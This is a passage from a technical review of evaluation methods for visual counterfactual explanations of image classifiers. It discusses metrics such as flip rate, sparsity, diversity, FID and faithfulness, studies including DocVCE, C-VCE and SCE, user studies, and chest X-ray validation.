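The average leaves out the largest difference. If an edit changes four attribute scores by 2.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the last three average 0.2 and the sparsity is 1 − 0.2/2.0 = 0.9. An edit with changes of 0.02, 0.004, 0.002 and 0 also scores 0.9, although it may be invisible. An edit that changes only one attribute scores 1, even if the classifier ignores that attribute. The score also excludes changes to anything that is not on the list of attributes.

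Diversity requires at least two counterfactual images of the same original. Bender and colleagues compare the directions of the two changes:

diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂).

Two edits that change the same attributes in the same proportions score 0. If one edit changes only the hair and the other only the mouth, they score 1. But two random changes to 40 attributes would also score close to 1, because random directions in so many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. If a classifier uses only one feature, two accurate explanations will look alike and score near 0.

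Delzer and Bender want each image to change a single concept and the whole set to reveal every feature the classifier relies on. They note that the qualities of a good counterfactual explanation sometimes conflict.

### A full protocol for documents

Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) give a detailed example of the usual evaluation in *DocVCE*. Their system explains classifiers that sort scanned pages into types such as letter, memo and scientific article. They tested three classifiers on each of three sets of random pages: 10,000 from a collection of business documents called RVL-CDIP, 2,500 from a second collection and 1,000 from a third.

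They picked each page's target class at random from the five most similar classes, or from the three most similar in the collection with only six classes. They reported the flip rate, the classifier's average confidence in the target class, L1, L2, LPIPS, FID and sFID.

DocVCE first makes a counterfactual page with a diffusion model. It then divides the page into patches and puts the original content back wherever the classifier still gives the target class with nearly the same confidence. If restoring a patch changes the answer, the system tries smaller patches within it. This table shows the effect of the restoration on RVL-CDIP:

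| Classifier | Restoration | Flip rate | Confidence | L1 | LPIPS | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Before | 84.5% | 97.6% | 6,723 | 0.14 | 8.98 | 9.49 |
| ResNet-50 | After | 84.5% | 89.6% | 1,792 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 4.14 |
| DiT-B | Before | 99.1% | 99.9% | 7,159 | 0.15 | 10.04 | 10.33 |
| DiT-B | After | 99.1% | 93.2% | 1,681 | 0.04 | 2.17 | 3.58 |

The flip rate stays the same because the system never restores a patch that would undo the flip. Closeness improves, but confidence falls. Saifullah and colleagues state that confidence never drops by more than their limit of 10 percentage points, but for ResNet-50 on another collection, average confidence fell from 88.0% to 69.0%. The limit may apply to each patch separately, which would let small losses add up.

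The lower FID is weaker evidence of realism than it appears, because restoring original pixels makes the pages resemble the originals even if the remaining edits look wrong.

The restored pages are easier to read, however. The diffusion model turned one letter into a memo by changing the title, the header and the signature. After restoration, only the new header remained. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that the other changes were unnecessary. That is correct for this flip, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores signatures, because the new signature might also have been enough on its own.

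### Flip rate against realism

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* introduces C-VCE, a diffusion model with a built-in layer of named concepts that users can switch on and off. The researchers added smiles to CelebA faces and compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed images.

| | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 99.84% | 97.88% |
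| Average L1 | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |
| Same person, according to a face-recognition network | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Images in which a face detector fails | 3.84% | 2.44% |
| sFID | 11.65 | 11.42 |

L-DVCE does better on flips and identity, and C-VCE does better on closeness, so the choice between them depends on which measure matters most.

The researchers also varied the strength of the edits. As L-DVCE's flip rate approached 100%, its sFID rose above 24, and the faces developed white patches and glowing teeth. In the table, L-DVCE already flips 99.84% of decisions with an sFID of 11.65, so the stronger edits more than doubled the sFID and flipped at most 0.16 percentage points more decisions. A stronger setting affects every image, including those that had already flipped. Methods that stop each search once the decision flips, such as Bender and colleagues' SCE, avoid some of this damage.

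The C-VCE paper plots realism against the flip rate for several settings, which is more informative than a single row of scores. On most of these plots, C-VCE's images were closer to the originals than L-DVCE's at the same flip rate.

A second experiment shows that people can disagree about what realism should mean. When the researchers tried to add beards to women, L-DVCE flipped 74.8% of decisions and C-VCE only 1.3%. They count C-VCE's result as a success because bearded women are rare in CelebA. But an investigator studying how a classifier responds to beards on women needs those images, which C-VCE would rarely produce. *Causal-Adapter* treats a woman with a beard as the correct result of the same edit.

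### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

A flip rate depends on the classifier as well as the method. Before restoration, Saifullah and colleagues' method flipped 84.5% of ResNet-50's decisions and 99.1% of DiT-B's on RVL-CDIP. If two papers had each tested this method on only one of these classifiers, readers might have wrongly concluded that the paper using DiT-B had a better method.

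The number of edits needed also depends on the target class. In the region-swapping study by Goyal, Wu and colleagues, turning a bird into a randomly chosen species took 7.4 swaps on average, but turning it into a similar species took 5.3.

FID, a measure of image realism, tends to be higher when calculated from fewer images, so a score from 1,000 images is not comparable with one from 10,000. Chowdhury and colleagues also calculated FID with different networks, training their own for digits and clothes but using a standard one for blood cells and faces.

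Metrics with the same name can be calculated or used differently. Saifullah and colleagues report L1 in the thousands, apparently because they add up the changes over the whole page, while the C-VCE researchers report an average per value. The C-VCE researchers also describe sFID as a comparison of local windows within images, which differs from Jeanneret and colleagues' definition. LPIPS has at least three uses. Saifullah and colleagues use it to measure closeness and Chowdhury and colleagues use it to measure sparsity, and in both cases a high value is bad. The DiME researchers used it between two counterfactual images to measure diversity, so a high value is good.

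Averaging distance only over successful flips can also favor a method that fails on hard images. Suppose method A flips 50 easy images at a distance of 2 each and fails on 50 hard ones. Method B flips the same easy images at the same distance, and the hard ones at a distance of 6. Method A's average is 2 and method B's is 4, although A never made a closer image than B. A fair comparison uses the same classifier, images and target classes for both methods, and averages distance only over the images that both flipped.

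### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Bender and colleagues propose to start from what an explanation is for. They take three requirements that William Swartout and Johanna Moore set out in 1993 for expert systems, an older kind of AI program built from explicit rules:

- Fidelity: the explanation describes what the classifier really does.
- Understandability: a person can take it in quickly.
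- Sufficiency: it contains enough information to act on.

The researchers measure understandability by sparsity and sufficiency by diversity. They measure fidelity in two ways. The first is the share of decision flips that also occur in a distilled copy of the classifier. The second, the dominant rate, applies when a classifier has two competing features and the researchers know which one dominates its decisions. It is the share of counterfactual images that change the dominant feature, divided by the share of cases in which that feature dominates. For example, if the background dominates in 80% of cases but only 60% of the images change it, the rate is 75%.

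A further test retrains the classifier on its own counterfactual images, with the help of a simulated user who knows the correct labels. The gain is the share of errors that this removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before.

Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the errors, so the gain is 50%. The researchers measure accuracy on images without the misleading correlation. These are their results for the smile classifier that had learned to use a copyright tag:

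| Method | Flips confirmed by the copy | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 55.9% | 70.0% | 29.3% | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 12.4% | 74.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 14.8% | 86.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 100.0% | 81.7% | 72.5% | 30.9% | 69.6% |

SCE, which Bender and colleagues designed to meet these requirements, also had the largest gain in the other three tests of repair. But on tissue images from different hospitals, its gain was only 22.0%, compared with 16.3% for FastDiME. For the ordinary smile classifier, ACE did better than SCE on some measures, with more flips (99% against 81%), a higher share of confirmed flips and better sparsity.

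Removing parts of SCE shows that the individual scores are only loosely related to usefulness. On the synthetic images of squares, the complete system had a gain of 93.4%. Without the mechanism that makes its images differ, diversity fell from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the gain fell only to 89.9%. Without the smoothed copy of the classifier that guides the search, SCE scored 100% on sparsity even though it flipped just 2% of decisions and had no gain.

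Gain is the most informative of these scores, because an explanation that looks good but does not reveal the flaw will not help to remove it. Bender and colleagues compare the test to a reproducible user study in which nobody can favour an explanation because it matches their expectations. But the simulated user already has knowledge that a real investigator lacks, and a person might miss a small change that the simulation handles easily.

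### How much bias should an explanation show?

If a classifier has a known bias, researchers can also compare that bias with the bias in its counterfactual images. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* does this for a smile classifier trained on smiling men and unsmiling women. If the classifier confuses smiling with gender, its counterfactual images should sometimes change the person's gender too.

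Earlier work reported how often counterfactual images changed an attribute such as gender. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* compares that figure with the classifier's measured bias. If the classifier's bias were 40% and the images changed gender 90% of the time, the images would exaggerate the bias. Under the earlier measure, they would still look better at detecting bias than images that changed gender 40% of the time. The comparison requires a known bias, so it cannot be used to search for unknown ones.

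### Faithfulness to the classifier's features

Chowdhury and colleagues list six criteria: flipping the classifier's prediction, realism, closeness, sparsity, diversity and faithfulness. They define faithfulness as consistency with what the classifier has learned, by which they mean both its way of turning images into features and its boundaries between classes.

Mirror-CFE chooses a point in the classifier's feature space before it generates the image. Chowdhury and colleagues can therefore run the finished image through the classifier and measure how far the result is from the intended point. The average difference between the intended and actual confidence was 1.4 percentage points for digits, 2.4 for clothes and 1.5 for blood cells. The distances between intended and actual features were 0.012, 0.013 and 0.085, respectively.

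These figures show that the generator usually produces images with the features specified by Mirror-CFE. They do not show that Mirror-CFE is more faithful than other methods, because the others have no intended point and so receive no score. Training also penalises the same differences that the test measures. An adversarial image could pass the test too, since it may produce exactly the specified features even if a person can learn nothing from looking at it.

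Chowdhury and colleagues test for adversarial images by blurring each counterfactual slightly and checking whether the classifier still assigns the target class. The blur should destroy faint patterns and leave visible changes intact. Mirror-CFE's images of clothes and blood cells passed in 99% of cases when the researchers stopped just past the decision boundary. Yet the researchers describe most of the examples they show from this stage as adversarial, so the test seems to miss some adversarial images.

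Blurring can also create flips. Only 2% of the digits generated by REVISE, an older method, reached the target class, but 15% did after blurring. Its images were nevertheless the closest to the originals by L1 and the most realistic by FID. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that such good scores may come from adversarial images, but REVISE flips so few decisions that its scores may instead reflect how little it changes the images.

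### Whether people learn from the images

None of these scores involves a person looking at the images. Goyal, Wu and colleagues tested whether region swapping could teach people to tell bird species apart. Their 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, each took part in about six short sessions. In each session, a student learned two species, called "Alpha" and "Bravo", from nine training images and then classified five new images from memory.

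When students made a mistake in training, one version of the lesson highlighted the regions the method would swap between the two birds. Another showed a Grad-CAM heat map, and a third told them only that they were wrong.

| Feedback after a mistake | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual regions | 78.8% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 74.3% |
| No explanation | 71.1% |

The differences are small. With five test images per session, the counterfactual regions led to about 0.4 more correct answers than no explanation and 0.2 more than the heat map. Goyal, Wu and colleagues report confidence levels of 87% and 51% for these differences, both below the usual 95%, and call for further study of the comparison with heat maps. People without machine learning knowledge improved more, from 61.7% to 72.4%, but there were only nine of them.

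The lesson also taught people about birds rather than about the classifier, so a student could learn a real difference between two species without finding out whether the classifier uses it.

The original method swapped matching parts, such as a beak for a beak, only 20% of the time. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) introduced a method that matches parts more consistently and tested it on 25 online workers, who learned better from its images than from those of two earlier methods. But the researchers chose images for which their method matched parts better than the others did. The result shows that matching helps, but the study didn't measure how much the method would help on ordinary images.

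*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) comes closer to testing whether people learn the truth about a classifier. The researchers built a dataset with two known biases and asked 240 participants which attributes a classifier relied on. Some participants saw counterfactual images from an invertible neural network, others saw concepts that another method had found automatically, and the rest saw only sample images grouped by the classifier's score. Neither explanation method did better overall than the grouped samples, although participants identified some features more accurately with the counterfactual images.

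This result matters because looking through sorted images takes little effort and needs no generator. The result comes from an older generator, so newer image editors might do better, but they would need to beat the same baseline to show that.

In a 2023 study of the OCTET system, participants examined counterfactual street scenes for the right-turn classifier that GIFT later tested. About 65% found the planted bias about vehicles on the left. This figure would be more informative alongside the share who found the bias by looking at ordinary photographs sorted by the classifier's score.

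*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studies how people use explanations they can control. Participants looked at explanations for bird classifications, and in one version they could replace an attribute of the bird and see the edited image with an updated explanation. This lets people test their own ideas, including with edits that don't change the classification. However, the researchers used mock-ups to control what everyone saw, so the study can show how people respond to such a tool but not whether a real generator would give them accurate images.

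### Chest X-rays and expert readers

In medicine, counterfactual explanations can be checked against established measurements that don't depend on the target classifier. In *Explaining the Blackbox Smoothly*, Singla and colleagues (2023) used a GAN to gradually alter chest X-rays until a classifier's diagnosis changed. For an enlarged heart, they measured the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Doctors usually regard a ratio above 0.5 as a sign of enlargement. If an edit towards "enlarged heart" widens the heart from 13 to 15 centimetres in a chest 28 centimetres wide, the ratio rises from 0.46 to 0.54.

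For fluid around the lungs, they checked the costophrenic recess, the sharp angle at the lower edge of each lung where fluid tends to collect. A doctor can use both measurements to judge whether the edit made a medically meaningful change, but not to establish that this change caused the flip, because the GAN may also have altered other parts of the X-ray.

Singla and colleagues also asked radiology residents to compare four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, images from another GAN called CycleGAN, and their own counterfactual images. Only their own images significantly improved the residents' self-rated understanding of the classifier's decision compared with no explanation. But an expert who finds an explanation clear may still be wrong about the classifier. Testing for such mistakes would require a medical classifier with a known flaw, like the street classifier in the OCTET study.
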